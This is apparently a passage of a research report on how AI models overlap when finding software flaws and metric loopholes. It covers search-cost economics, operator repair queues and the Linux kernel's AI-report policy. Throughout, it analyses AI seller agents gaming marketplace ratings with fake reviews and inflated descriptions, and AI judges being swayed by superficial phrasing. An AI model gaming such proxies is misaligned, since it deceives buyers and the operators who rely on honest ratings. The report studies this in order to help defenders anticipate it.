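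Models also reject some of the real flaws they find. Galea Curmi and Wilde rechecked the reports that 12 of the models had rejected on their second look. Those models had kept 3,979 correct findings, including some unrelated to security, and had rejected 455 others that were also correct. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% of its correct findings, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept only 77%. A seller's agent could likewise think of a workable loophole and dismiss it. A stricter self-check raises the miss probability without making the model worse at searching, so two models that notice the same things can end up with different lists if one is more cautious.

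The study included no human searchers for comparison. The 265 flaws in a public production program suggest that AI finds many that the maintainers had missed, although Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that maintainers may have known of some and accepted the risk. They also cite an AI system at Google that found a flaw in the SQLite database that extensive automated testing had missed. These examples don't show how much people find that models miss, so it remains unclear whether adding human sellers to a marketplace of AI agents would increase coverage.

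### Fourteen models repairing known flaws

A year earlier, Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 14 models Java functions, told them that each contained a vulnerability, and asked for corrected versions. Each model got one attempt per function, and a repair counted only if it passed tests that trigger the flaw. The study used 15 real flaws from public records and 41 artificial ones, made by altering the repaired code to bring back the original flaw.

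Between them, the 14 models repaired eight of the real flaws and ten of the artificial ones. More than one model repaired 16 of these 18. Garg and Degiovanni conclude that models succeed on the same tractable cases and that combining them would bring limited benefit. They didn't test a combination, though, and their counts are less discouraging. The two best models repaired 14 flaws each, while all 14 models together repaired 18, or 29% more.

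The two studies can be compared on roughly the same scale by calculating the share of single attempts that succeeded on flaws where at least one model succeeded.

| | Flaws with at least one success | Average success per attempt | Flaws with exactly one successful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws (Galea Curmi and Wilde) | 265 | 26% | 14% |
| Repairing real flaws (Garg and Degiovanni) | 8 | 63% | 13% |
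| Repairing artificial flaws (Garg and Degiovanni) | 10 | 31% | 10% |

The repair study's results on artificial flaws are much like the scanning study's. The models converge on the same flaws only among the real ones, of which there are eight. The repair paper is also inconsistent about this overlap. According to one passage, usually only one model fixed any given artificial flaw, but in the paper's own tally this was true of only one flaw in ten, and about four models fixed each flaw on average. The scanning study's average would be higher with fewer scans, because the rarest flaws would drop off the list. Even so, the apparent conflict between the studies rests mostly on the eight real flaws and a choice of emphasis.

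All 14 models repaired one real flaw, in an encryption library, with the same two-line change as the official repair. They may have seen that repair in training, since the flaw dates from 2013 and its record is public, but the paper doesn't establish this. All 14 failed to repair another real flaw, in software that reads image files, because a full repair also required upgrading a library in a separate file that they weren't shown. No choice of models would have prevented this failure, because the task left out information they needed. Sellers who see only their own ratings could similarly miss a loophole in how the operator calculates those ratings, whatever model they use.

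Smaller studies are divided in the same way. *QuiLL* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-4 and a small model from Meta, to judge and explain 15 real flaws. The models largely succeeded on the same flaws, and there were others that no model explained correctly. The paper suggests that models cope with familiar patterns and struggle with rare ones. It charts the overlap but gives no figure for it.

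*Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found more variety among several code models trained to label functions as vulnerable or safe. The models got similar overall scores, but each identified some vulnerable functions that others missed. The same was true of versions of a single model saved at different stages of its training. A marketplace could therefore contain more kinds of searcher than models if sellers fine-tune the same model to different degrees.

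Sun and colleagues also tested ways of combining models. On datasets where vulnerable functions were rare, only boosting outperformed single models. It trains each new copy with extra weight on the cases that earlier copies got wrong, deliberately making the copies differ where that helps. A company that wanted to find loopholes systematically could use boosting with one model, which would make its population more diverse than a casual mixture of products from different makers.

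### Models from different makers

People who recommend using several suppliers assume that models from different companies fail differently. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption in groups of agents that work together. In one test, an agent wrote code for 280 security-relevant tasks while four others reviewed it for security, correctness, efficiency and readability over five rounds. The reviewers reduced vulnerabilities overall, by up to half, but among the programs they considered fit for use, certain vulnerabilities became more common from round to round.

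Several of these vulnerabilities were the same whichever model played the agents. One lets an attacker redirect users to another site, and another lets unchecked input into log files. The vulnerabilities persisted when the researchers had one model write code and another review it, testing all six possible pairings of three models. They also had panels of agents review 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The same research areas did well or badly under every model, and the gap between areas widened as the agents talked.

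If this holds for loopholes, sellers on different models would overlook the same ones, and so might the AI reviewers an operator uses to catch them. The experiment is weaker evidence about sellers who search alone, because its agents read each other's opinions in every round, which makes them more like sellers who watch and copy each other. Differences between the agents' scores typically shrank by at least half. In a hiring version of the test, the researchers gave one agent biased instructions for two rounds, and the rest of the panel kept the bias after the instructions were removed. The result suggests that a mixed marketplace loses some of its variety once its members start talking to each other.

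Ganesh and colleagues see their result as part of a wider pattern of similarity among models. They cite Kim and co-authors (2025) on correlated errors in language models, and Jiang and co-authors and Gorecki and Hardt (both 2026) on similarity across model families. They contrast this similarity with multiplicity, the fact that many models can be equally accurate on the same data while disagreeing about individual cases. Many such models could exist while the ones companies build are alike, because companies train on much the same text and aim at much the same benchmarks. Consistent with this, Ross and colleagues found that more capable pairs of models were more correlated.

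Present evidence suggests that a model from another maker searches somewhat differently from another copy of the same model. On the same naming questions in Ballestero and colleagues' study, two different models agreed less often than two copies of one model, but more often than two people. Models from different makers also seem to share weak spots for the same types of flaw, but differ in which particular flaws of each type they find. An operator could therefore expect sellers using three different models to try the same families of tricks as sellers using one, but to find more variations on them.

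### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as the same find. Galea Curmi and Wilde count flaws by root cause and get 265. These fall into 11 categories, and the two largest hold almost half of the flaws. Any two capable scanners will both report something in those two categories, so their finds overlap almost completely when counted by category, but may overlap by half when counted by root cause. Ganesh and colleagues count categories, which largely explains why they found that rerunning a model changed little, while Galea Curmi and Wilde found that it added a third.

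The right level of detail for counting loopholes depends on what the operator can repair. If banning unverified reviewers closes every way of posting fake reviews, those methods are one loophole, and searchers who find different methods have found the same loophole. But if each method needs its own repair, they are separate loopholes, and the searchers complement each other. Matching reports is also error-prone at the finer level. Galea Curmi and Wilde call it the hardest part of scaling up their study, because models describe the same mistake in different words or merge several mistakes into one report. Each missed match counts one find as two and makes the models look more diverse than they are.

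Overlap depends on the kind of flaw, even within a single study. The 48 scans found 265 security flaws and 511 ordinary programming errors. About 35% of the ordinary errors were found by only one model, compared with 14% of the security flaws. The prompt was mainly about security and listed the types of flaw to look for, so all the models looked for those types, but they reported ordinary errors only when they happened to notice them. If every seller's agent in a marketplace got the same guide to gaming ratings, the share of tricks found by only one agent would probably be closer to 14%.

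Open-ended searches leave more room for variety than set questions do. A scanner in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study chose where to look in about 150 files, while the models in the repair study were given a single faulty function to fix. Searching for loopholes is closer to scanning, because nobody tells a seller that a loophole exists or where it is.

Models trained on the same internet have read the same reports of old flaws, so a test built from public records probably overstates how alike they are at finding new ones. Every model is likely to know the loopholes that people write about most, such as fake reviews and rejoining under a new name. Variety among searchers should therefore matter little for those and much more for loopholes specific to one marketplace.

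Overlap also changes with skill, and it is lowest at middling skill, where each searcher finds a good share of the flaws and misses a good share. The scanning study's 26% per attempt falls in this range. Weak searchers overlap more because they can reach only the easiest flaws, as with Gemma's 23 or the older models that Safdar and colleagues tested. Searchers who find everything also overlap, since they all find the same flaws. If models keep improving, they would go from finding only a proxy's easiest loopholes to finding all of them, provided the set of loopholes is fixed. Choosing sellers with different models would make a difference only for part of that time.

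### Loopholes in metrics

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often different searchers find the same loopholes in a metric or benchmark. The market simulations come closest. Lei and colleagues recorded how often GPT-4o sellers planned to use each of several loopholes, which is roughly one model's success rate on each. Tang and colleagues compared five models, but only on one loophole, inflated descriptions. How often a model uses a loophole is also not the same as how likely it is to find it.

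Low overlap between searchers for software flaws may be a poor guide to overlap between sellers looking for loopholes in a star rating. A large program contains hundreds of flaws, so two searchers can easily find different ones. A star rating may have a dozen loopholes or fewer, so searchers who each find several will find many of the same ones, whatever their skills. A metric that depends on an AI judge, however, could have a very large number of loopholes, because every phrase that wins undeserved approval is one. Galea Curmi and Wilde cite evidence that superficial changes to an answer can sway such judges, and phrases that sway them would be easy to collect and count.

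Researchers could measure this with existing methods. They could build a test marketplace with known loopholes, give agents on several models the same tools and instructions, and run each model ten or more times with no memory of earlier runs. They would then compare how many loopholes two runs of one model both find with how many two different models both find, as in the formula for software flaws. Repeating the test with several sets of instructions would separate the variety that comes from prompts from the variety that comes from models. Galea Curmi and Wilde's two scans per configuration show that results can differ a lot between runs. The repair study ran each model only once, so it couldn't detect that difference.

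## What changes when an extra search costs almost nothing

In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, a second scan by the same model added about a third to the flaws from the first. Whether anyone runs a second scan, or a fiftieth, depends on what it costs. A searcher who wants to make money should keep going as long as

p · V > c

where p is the chance that the next search finds a new loophole, V is what that loophole would earn, and c is the search cost.

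Suppose every search has a 1% chance of success. A seller who spends half an hour on each search, and values that time at $10, should only look for loopholes worth more than $1,000. If an AI agent can do the same search for 10 cents, that threshold drops to $10.

Cheap search also brings in sellers who never looked for loopholes before. The same loophole usually earns a small seller less than a large one, so only large sellers look when searches are expensive. The table uses a hypothetical loophole that adds 5% to a seller's yearly profit.

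| Cost of one search | Smallest loophole worth looking for | Yearly profit above which a seller looks |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| $1 | $100 | $2,000 |
| $0.10 | $10 | $200 |
| $0.01 | $1 | $20 |

If a tenth of the sellers make more than $20,000 a year, then at $10 a search the share exploiting the rating can't pass 10% unless the other sellers copy them. At one cent, almost every seller searches. The sellers don't have to become more alike, so cheaper search speeds up mass exploitation of the rating in both diverse and uniform populations.

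In practice, a searcher doesn't know p and should lower its estimate after each failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rating has a certain loophole, that the loophole is worth $100, and that each search has a 10% chance of finding it if it exists. If a search costs $1, the searcher should give up after 21 failures, which leaves an 11% chance of missing a loophole that exists. If a search costs one cent, the searcher should give up after 66 failures, about three times as many, and the chance of missing it falls to 0.1%.

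### Why each new fault costs more than the last

The best data on the effect of extra searching come from fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analyzed more than four CPU years of runs by two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs. They conclude that with twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But each doubling of the machines adds only roughly the same number of new bugs in a given time, so the number of machines must grow exponentially for the number of new bugs to grow linearly.

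The halved time is more an assumption than a finding. Böhme and Falk didn't run extra machines for their main results. They divided the recorded times by the number of machines, as if the machines shared every discovery instantly and without overhead. On that basis, 512 machines need less than a minute to produce as many crashing test runs as one machine produces in almost six hours. There is better support for the finding that new bugs take more and more machine time to find. A six-hour run stands in for six machines working for an hour, and discoveries became rarer as the recorded runs went on.

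In a small trial with machines that did run side by side, 32 fuzzers that shared their useful inputs with one another reached much more of the program than 32 that didn't. The fuzzers that didn't share did little better than ones that generate inputs without learning from the results. Copies of a model that pool what they learn should likewise gain more from extra searches than copies that work alone.

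The data on actual vulnerabilities are narrower than the headline suggests, because they come from 25 programs with one known vulnerability each. They show in how many programs the flaw was found, not how many flaws were found in a single program. For single programs, Böhme and Falk measured how much of the code the inputs reached. Some programs did worse than the law predicts, with each doubling of the machines adding less coverage than the one before.

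Each doubling of the number of machines finds about the same number of additional faults because faults differ enormously in difficulty. In Böhme and Falk's simulation, one machine finds a given fault within the time limit with probability 2^(−X), where X is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 32. Some faults turn up almost at once, while others would take billions of machines. Doubling the machines raises the highest X they are likely to find by about one. If there are 1,000 faults, that is about 31 more per doubling, whether the number of machines goes from one to two or from a thousand to two thousand.

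The law fails if there is only one fault or all faults are equally hard. Doubling the searches then nearly doubles a small chance of success, and the growth slows only once the chance reaches about 63%.

A star rating may have only a dozen loopholes. If their difficulty were spread as in the simulation, each new one would take about six times as many searches as the one before, and making searches ten times cheaper would expose one or two more on the same budget. Nobody has measured how the difficulty of loopholes is spread, so these numbers only illustrate how slowly the number of loopholes found on a fixed budget grows as searches get cheaper.

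Böhme and Falk also imagine a company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It moves to 2.5 million, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker would then need 250 million machines to find another five in the same time. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines has about a 15% chance or less of finding even one. That seems too low by their own law. Five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 expected bugs per doubling, so the attacker would have roughly an even chance of finding at least one.

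### Language models that try again

Language models show a similar pattern when they attempt the same problem many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2 real problems from software projects, each with tests that check a proposed repair. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. Each doubling of the attempts added about six percentage points at first and a little under five later, which is close to Böhme and Falk's law. The models are now old, but repeated attempts helped almost all of them, and they ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

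Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that such slow growth is odd. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^k

which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 math problems and found that it held for each one. The average over all the problems nevertheless improved much more slowly, following a power law. The reason is that a few problems had tiny values of p. After many attempts the model has solved nearly everything else, and those few make up most of what remains.

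They also prove that the power law appears exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) for some positive b. The unsolved share then falls in proportion to k^(−b) when k is large. If b is 1, as when all values of p are equally common, halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts. It takes four times as many if b is 0.5 and sixteen times as many if b is 0.25.

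The operator of a rating could use this to forecast how well the rating would withstand agents that search many times. On synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b from how often single attempts succeed, which took 100 to 10,000 times less computation than the usual method of fitting the curve directly. An operator could plant loopholes in a test marketplace, count how often one model finds each, and extrapolate to far more attempts than it could run itself. The forecast depends most on the loopholes that the model almost never finds, which are the hardest to measure.

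### Buying more searches in place of a second model

In the four-loophole example, A has only a 0.05 chance per search of finding each of the two loopholes that B finds easily, and B has the same chance on the two that A finds easily. Five searches by each agent find 3.90 of the four loopholes on average. A alone needs 60 searches to match that, six times as many as the pair. Extra searches can therefore replace diversity when each search takes few resources.

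Using the second model saves money only if setting it up costs less than the extra searches it replaces. Suppose it would cost $200 to adapt a seller's tools to B. If a search costs less than $4, the 50 extra searches by A cost less than that, so the seller should stay with A. Falling search costs can thus make a population more uniform, since they weaken each searcher's reason to use several models.

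The weaker A's weak spots are, the more searches A needs to match a mixed population. If A's chance of finding each of its two difficult loopholes is 0.01 per search instead of 0.05, and B's weak spots change in the same way, A needs 281 searches to match ten mixed ones. At 0.001 it needs 2,777. At zero it never finds more than two of the four loopholes, however many searches it runs.

Brown and colleagues tested models on a set of competitive programming problems. A small model called Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of them with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none, even with 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that their training included too little code. They also note that a model that gives every possible output some probability would eventually solve every problem. So when a model never succeeds, its chance of success may be above zero but too small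 to pay for enough attempts. At 10 cents a search, a loophole that one search in a million finds costs $100,000 on average to find.

Sometimes p, the chance that a single search succeeds, really is zero, and repeating the search doesn't help. A seller's agent that can't open a second account will never discover what a second account makes possible, though an agent with a different tool might. Security researchers who discussed Böhme and Falk's results on Twitter made a similar point about fuzzing. One noted that a bug's difficulty depends on the fuzzer, because one with better methods of generating inputs can find the bug with a small fraction of the computing effort. Repeating a search doesn't change p, but using a different searcher may raise it by a factor of a thousand.

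### Model releases as dates of discovery

Copies of one model that search separately can find quite different things, as when two scans by GLM-5.3 overlapped by about half. Their finds become more alike as each copy searches more. The table shows this for two sellers who both use A in the four-loophole example. Overlap is again shared finds as a percentage of all finds, here calculated from expected numbers.

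| Searches by each seller | Loopholes per seller | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 30% |
| 10 | 2.80 | 71% |
| 60 | 3.91 | 96% |

After 60 searches each, the two sellers know almost exactly the same loopholes, although they searched independently. Cheaper searches also make them find the loopholes at nearly the same time. If independent copies each find a loophole at a rate of 1% per day, it takes 230 days for 90% of them to find it. If they search a hundred times as often, it takes only 2.3 days, so the loophole comes into mass use almost at once without any coordination.

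When an extra search costs almost nothing, discovery depends on whether a capable model exists. Searching is useless until such a model is released, but then everyone who uses it can find the loophole within days, so the date of discovery moves towards the model's release date.

Suppose four companies' models become able to find a certain loophole in a rating at three-month intervals, starting today. If sellers are spread evenly over the four models, a quarter of them can exploit the rating today, half after three months and all of them after nine. If every seller uses the same company's model, they all gain the ability on the same day. That day is equally likely to be any of the four dates, so the average wait is 4.5 months. On average, the diverse market finds the loophole sooner and has half its sellers able to exploit it sooner, but it takes longer than the uniform market to reach nine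 tenths.

The example assumes that sellers stay with the model they have. If they can rent another just as easily, they will all switch to the first company's model once they hear that it works, and the whole market can exploit the rating today. That is faster than in either population in the example, and it requires both a variety of models to choose from and sellers who end up using the same one.

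There is little evidence so far on how closely discoveries follow releases. Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that people who query the same few public models find the same software flaws, so anything one user finds with a simple prompt loses its exclusive value almost immediately. The article appears on the website of AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding such flaws, and gives no data on when different users found the same one. GLM-5.3's two scans show that the claim, taken literally, is too strong for single searches, but it is more plausible if each user searches many times.

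Vlcek argues from market prices that rare discoveries have kept their value. The highest price that brokers pay for a way to break into a smartphone without any action by its owner rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now as much as $9 million, even though asking a model to look for a flaw costs pennies. Those prices may have risen partly because phones have become harder to break into, but they are consistent with easy flaws becoming worthless within days and the remaining flaws being ones that cheap search has almost no chance of finding. For a marketplace rating, the valuable loopholes would be those that only an unusual searcher can find, since everyone would have the easy ones.

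### What an attempt costs in 2026

Some searches already cost very little. In 2024, Brown and colleagues paid 0.7 cents per attempt with DeepSeek's model, 13 cents with GPT-4o and 17 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five attempts with DeepSeek's model solved more problems than one with either of the others, for less than a third of the cost. They didn't give the expensive models five attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model searches best, but it shows that cheap extra attempts can make up for lower ability.

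The strongest current models are much more expensive. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) measures the cost of AI agents on data tasks, using list prices from 6 October 2026. The average task costs $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the 5.5 cents it costs with a GLM model. Having several agents work together multiplies the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the type of model. A search for loopholes might take more or less work than one of these tasks, but the prices give a sense of scale. The table applies them to the four-loophole example.

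| A's chance on its two difficult loopholes | Searches A needs to match ten mixed searches | Cost at 5.5 cents each | Cost at $8.46 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | $3 | $508 |
| 0.01 | 281 | $15 | $2,377 |
| 0.001 | 2,777 | $153 | $23,493 |

A small seller could afford any of these with the cheap model, but only a large seller or a group that pools its money would go beyond the first row with the expensive one. So searching is almost free for loopholes that cheap models can find, but not for those that only the best models can find.

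Prices are falling, though it isn't clear how fast. The price per token, the unit in which companies charge for text, overstates the fall if newer models use more tokens for the same task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They find that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Earlier estimates based on token prices ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 per year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap partly to rising token use, and partly to the earlier estimates covering a longer period and fewer models.

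Other estimates disagree on whether tasks are getting cheaper more slowly than tokens. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates a 13-fold fall in price each year. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), that estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach a given performance and accounts for the number of tokens a model uses. Zhu's own index covers all models on sale and shows the price per token at constant quality falling by only about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). For completed tasks, Zhu found no clear fall in price and withdrew an earlier result. Token use was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, so the data couldn't show whether models had come to use more tokens or fewer.

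A searcher can pick the cheapest model that is good enough, so the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Epoch AI are more relevant to loopholes than an average over all models on sale. But those estimates hold performance fixed. The cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the models are larger and do more reasoning. Loopholes that an older model could find keep getting cheaper to find, while searching for new ones with the latest model keeps getting more expensive.

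Well-funded searchers can therefore find a loophole when the first capable model comes out, while everyone else can find it when a cheap model becomes capable. If the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it takes about two to three years to drop from $8.46 to 5.5 cents. Mass use is more likely to start after a cheap model becomes capable, unless an early finder shares the exploit.

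Zhu's data suggest that the later date also depends on new model releases. Prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and nearly all the decline at constant quality came from new models that offered more for a similar price. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu's index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026, but it uses list prices, so it misses discounts. Fortune (2026) reported in September that effective prices had fallen since the start of August by 38% for OpenAI's models and 22% for Anthropic's.

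### The cost of checking and using a find

Even when an extra search takes almost no effort, the searcher still has to check whether the candidate it finds works. Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 math problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.4% after 10,000. But someone still had to pick out the correct answer. Brown and colleagues tried two automatic methods, a majority vote and a model trained to score answers, and the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. With software, tests can do the checking, so extra attempts lead directly to more solved problems.

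Including these costs, a searcher should continue as long as

p · (V − u) > c + k

where k is the cost of checking one candidate and u is the cost of using a loophole once it has been found. Suppose p is 1%, the loophole is worth $100, and using it costs $20. If a check costs 50 cents, searching pays as long as a search costs less than 30 cents. If a check costs $1, searching doesn't pay even when it is free.

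Diversity also regains some of its value when checking each search costs money. A alone needs 60 searches to match ten by the mix, so at $1 a check, relying on A costs $50 more, however cheap the model gets. Time can be an even tighter limit. If a marketplace updates its ratings once a day and a seller can test only one trick at a time, A needs two months to find what the mix finds in ten days.

How much of this applies depends on the proxy. If an agent can run the scoring program itself, as with a benchmark whose tests are public, it can check each candidate in seconds, and extra searching is as powerful as the simple stopping rule suggests. On a live marketplace, a seller has to place real orders or post real reviews to test a candidate, and may lose the account. Using a loophole can still be cheap there. On the agent registry that Xiong and colleagues studied, the median cost of faking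 or destroying a reputation was lower than that of a single attempt with the cheap GLM model.

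## Whether a proxy can be repaired in time

A loophole does harm from the day someone first uses it until the operator closes it. To close it, the operator has to notice the gaming and find time to repair the loophole. The gaming is easy to notice when the agents are copies of one model. If a hundred sellers start posting the same kind of fake review in the same week, buyers complain, the pattern stands out, and one repair stops all of them. Sellers who search in different ways tend to find different loopholes, each with a few users, and the operator has to notice and repair each one separately.

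Suppose a loophole shows up as a burst of reviews from new accounts, and an honest seller has a 10% chance of such a burst in any week. With a hundred honest sellers, the operator sees about ten bursts a week, give or take three. If every seller uses the loophole, the operator sees a hundred. If only five do, it sees 14 or 15, which could easily happen in a week when every seller is honest.

### One loophole with a hundred users, or twenty with five

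Suppose 100 copies of a model use the same loophole. The operator notices after one day and takes four more to close it. By then, the copies have gamed the rating for five days each, or 500 agent-days in total.

In a diverse market, the same number of sellers use 20 loopholes, with five users each. The operator notices them after ten days and repairs them one at a time, in four days each. The first closes on day 14, the second on day 18 and the last on day 90. The total is

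5 × (14 + 18 + … + 90) = 5,200 agent-days

Most of this comes from loopholes waiting their turn, as the total shows when one part of the example changes.

| Diverse market | Agent-days of gaming |
|---|---|
| As described | 5,200 |
| Operator notices after one day instead of ten | 4,300 |
| Two repair teams instead of one | 3,200 |
| A separate team for every loophole | 1,400 |

A second repair team helps an operator more than much better monitoring does when there are many small loopholes, but it has nothing to do when there is one big loophole.

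The comparison assumes that sellers stop gaming when their loophole closes. If there are 20 loopholes and the copies find a new one as soon as the last is closed, they game for 100 days, or 10,000 agent-days. If the diverse sellers also move to whichever loopholes are still open, all of them keep gaming until day 90, for a total of 9,000 agent-days. The uniform population then loses its advantage, because both totals depend mainly on how long one team needs to close 20 loopholes. Copies are easier to deal with if they can't reach most of the 20, or if they need a long time to find each new one.

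Agent-days also count every day as equally bad, which is wrong if the marketplace pays rewards immediately and can't recover them. Suppose it pays each seller $1,000 on the day its rating first passes a certain mark. The copies all collect on the first day, so the operator loses $100,000, and closing the loophole four days later saves nothing. Now suppose that in the diverse market, a new group of five sellers finds its loophole every four days. The operator notices the first group on day 10 and stops all payments until it has checked the ratings. Three groups have collected by day 10, so the loss is $15,000.

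That lower loss depends on the groups starting at different times. If all 20 had started together, or the operator had kept paying during the repairs, the diverse sellers would have collected $100,000 too. If the operator held each payment for three days, it would notice the copies before paying any of them, but the diverse sellers would still collect $10,000.

### When the backlog grows

In practice, new loopholes appear while the operator is still repairing old ones. Suppose the operator notices λ new loopholes per day, a repair takes τ days, and s teams work in parallel. The backlog grows when

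λ > s / τ

If a team can close one loophole every four days and a new one arrives every three days, the backlog grows by one loophole every 12 days.

Loopholes can wait a long time for repair even when the team keeps up. If loopholes arrive at random and repair times vary widely, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait for a single team as τ · ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ = λτ is the share of its time the team is busy. The average wait is four days if the team is busy half the time, and 36 days if it is busy 90% of the time. If the team has little time to spare, a diverse population can do a lot of damage by finding loopholes only slightly faster than a uniform one.

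Copies of a model keep finding the same loopholes, which keeps λ, the rate at which new loopholes are found, low. But the duplicate reports can raise τ, the time it takes to repair each loophole. If a hundred people report the same loophole and the operator needs 20 minutes to read and recognize each report, the reports take 33 working hours, about as long as a four-day repair. Repairs can also open new loopholes. If each repair has a 20% chance of opening one, closing 20 loopholes and any that the repairs open takes 25 repairs on average.

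### The Linux kernel's security list

Developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, discuss most bugs in public, but people can report security bugs to a private mailing list. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, said in March 2026 that the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, most of the new reports were solid, but people using similar tools kept reporting the same bugs.

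On 3 May, Tarreau proposed *Documentation* (2026), a set of patches to the kernel's guide for reporting security bugs. He wrote that most reports concerned ordinary bugs whose finders had misunderstood what the kernel is supposed to protect against. He added a document listing what doesn't count as a security bug, such as attacks that need physical access to the machine. He also asked people who use AI to write short reports in plain text, test the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug), and propose a fix. Experienced reporters no longer had to copy the security team on messages to large groups of maintainers.

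Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wanted to go further and make every security bug found with AI public. He argued that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is by definition not secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, agreed. Tarreau wrote that the list had received about one duplicate a day in the previous week, with up to two duplicates for some bugs. He had also asked a model running on his own computer to look for one class of bug in all of the kernel's networking code. Without any hint, it found a bug that others had recently published. He concluded that when a language model finds a bug, other people will probably find it too, and someone may already be using it.

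Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that a bug anyone could find isn't necessarily known to many people, and that publishing it would draw the attention of people who would never have looked. He also asked whether the rule could be temporary, since a program contains only a finite number of bugs. Tarreau replied that criminals had probably had such bugs for weeks, and that keeping the reproducers private would slow down the unskilled attackers who do the most damage. Neither had data on what attackers knew. Peisach's worry is more serious when searchers differ, because most others may then be unable to find a bug that one person finds.

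That evening, Tarreau drafted the rule that went into the guide. Reporters must treat a bug found with AI as public, because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". They should say that they have a reproducer but not post it. Until then, the guide had asked them to keep reports off public lists unless a bug was already public or trivial to discover. Torvalds announced the change in mid-May and complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", as TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable* (2026) reported. People spent their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had fixed the bug weeks before.

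In November, Torvalds merged a longer revision by Tarreau that kept this reasoning but changed the procedure. According to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), reporters now post a fix and a description in public, leaving out how to exploit the bug, and send the report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that public fixes go through automated tests and review before anyone merges them, while a private fix skips these checks and ends up on the public lists anyway. Reporters must also answer questions within seven days, or the maintainers will probably drop the report.

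These rules shorten the queue. Reporters can see that someone has already posted a fix, so they have less reason to send a duplicate. They also do part of the repair themselves, with the same tools that found the bug. And because reports go straight to the maintainers of the affected code, many people can work on different bugs at once without waiting for one small team.

People were finding many different flaws despite the duplicate reports on the list. Maintainers record security flaws they fix as CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. They recorded about 500 per release through much of the 6.x series, over 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and over 1,500 with 7.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026). In July, they published 432 in less than two days. Wheeler (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, points out that they assign a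 CVE whenever they can't be sure that a bug is harmless, so the numbers overstate how many flaws an attacker could use. Many of the new CVEs are also minor. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that AI had prompted between a third and a half of the 648 patches his team handled in one cycle, and that these were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications. Even so, a threefold rise in recorded flaws would be hard to explain if people with AI tools were all finding the same few.

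Tarreau's figures suggest less duplication than the complaints do. If the list still received five to ten reports a day in May, one duplicate a day would be 10–20% of them, close to the rediscovery rates for human bug hunters. Torvalds's complaint also covers reports of bugs that maintainers had already fixed, and *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes these as another common problem. But 10–20% within a week is a lot for a program of over 40 million lines. If each report were a random pick from a pool of equally findable bugs, and the duplicates matched reports from the same week, the pool would hold only about 85 to 345 bugs. Maintainers were fixing many more than that in each release, so the tools seem to find some bugs more readily than others.

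The case can't show whether people with more varied tools would have found more flaws, because nobody has made that comparison. Torvalds blames the duplicates on people using the same tools, but he doesn't break them down by model. They might come from many people using one popular model, from different models having similar strengths, or from many people trying a new model in the same week. The number of people searching also rose as their tools improved, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the record number of flaws.

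A marketplace operator would receive fewer duplicate reports than kernel developers do and notice loopholes later, because people who report bugs want credit, whereas sellers who game a rating keep quiet. But the operator can make repairs more easily, since one change to the rating applies to everyone. A kernel fix protects only people who install it, and some devices still on sale run versions so old that their owners will probably never get one.

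### Shippers who stopped agreeing

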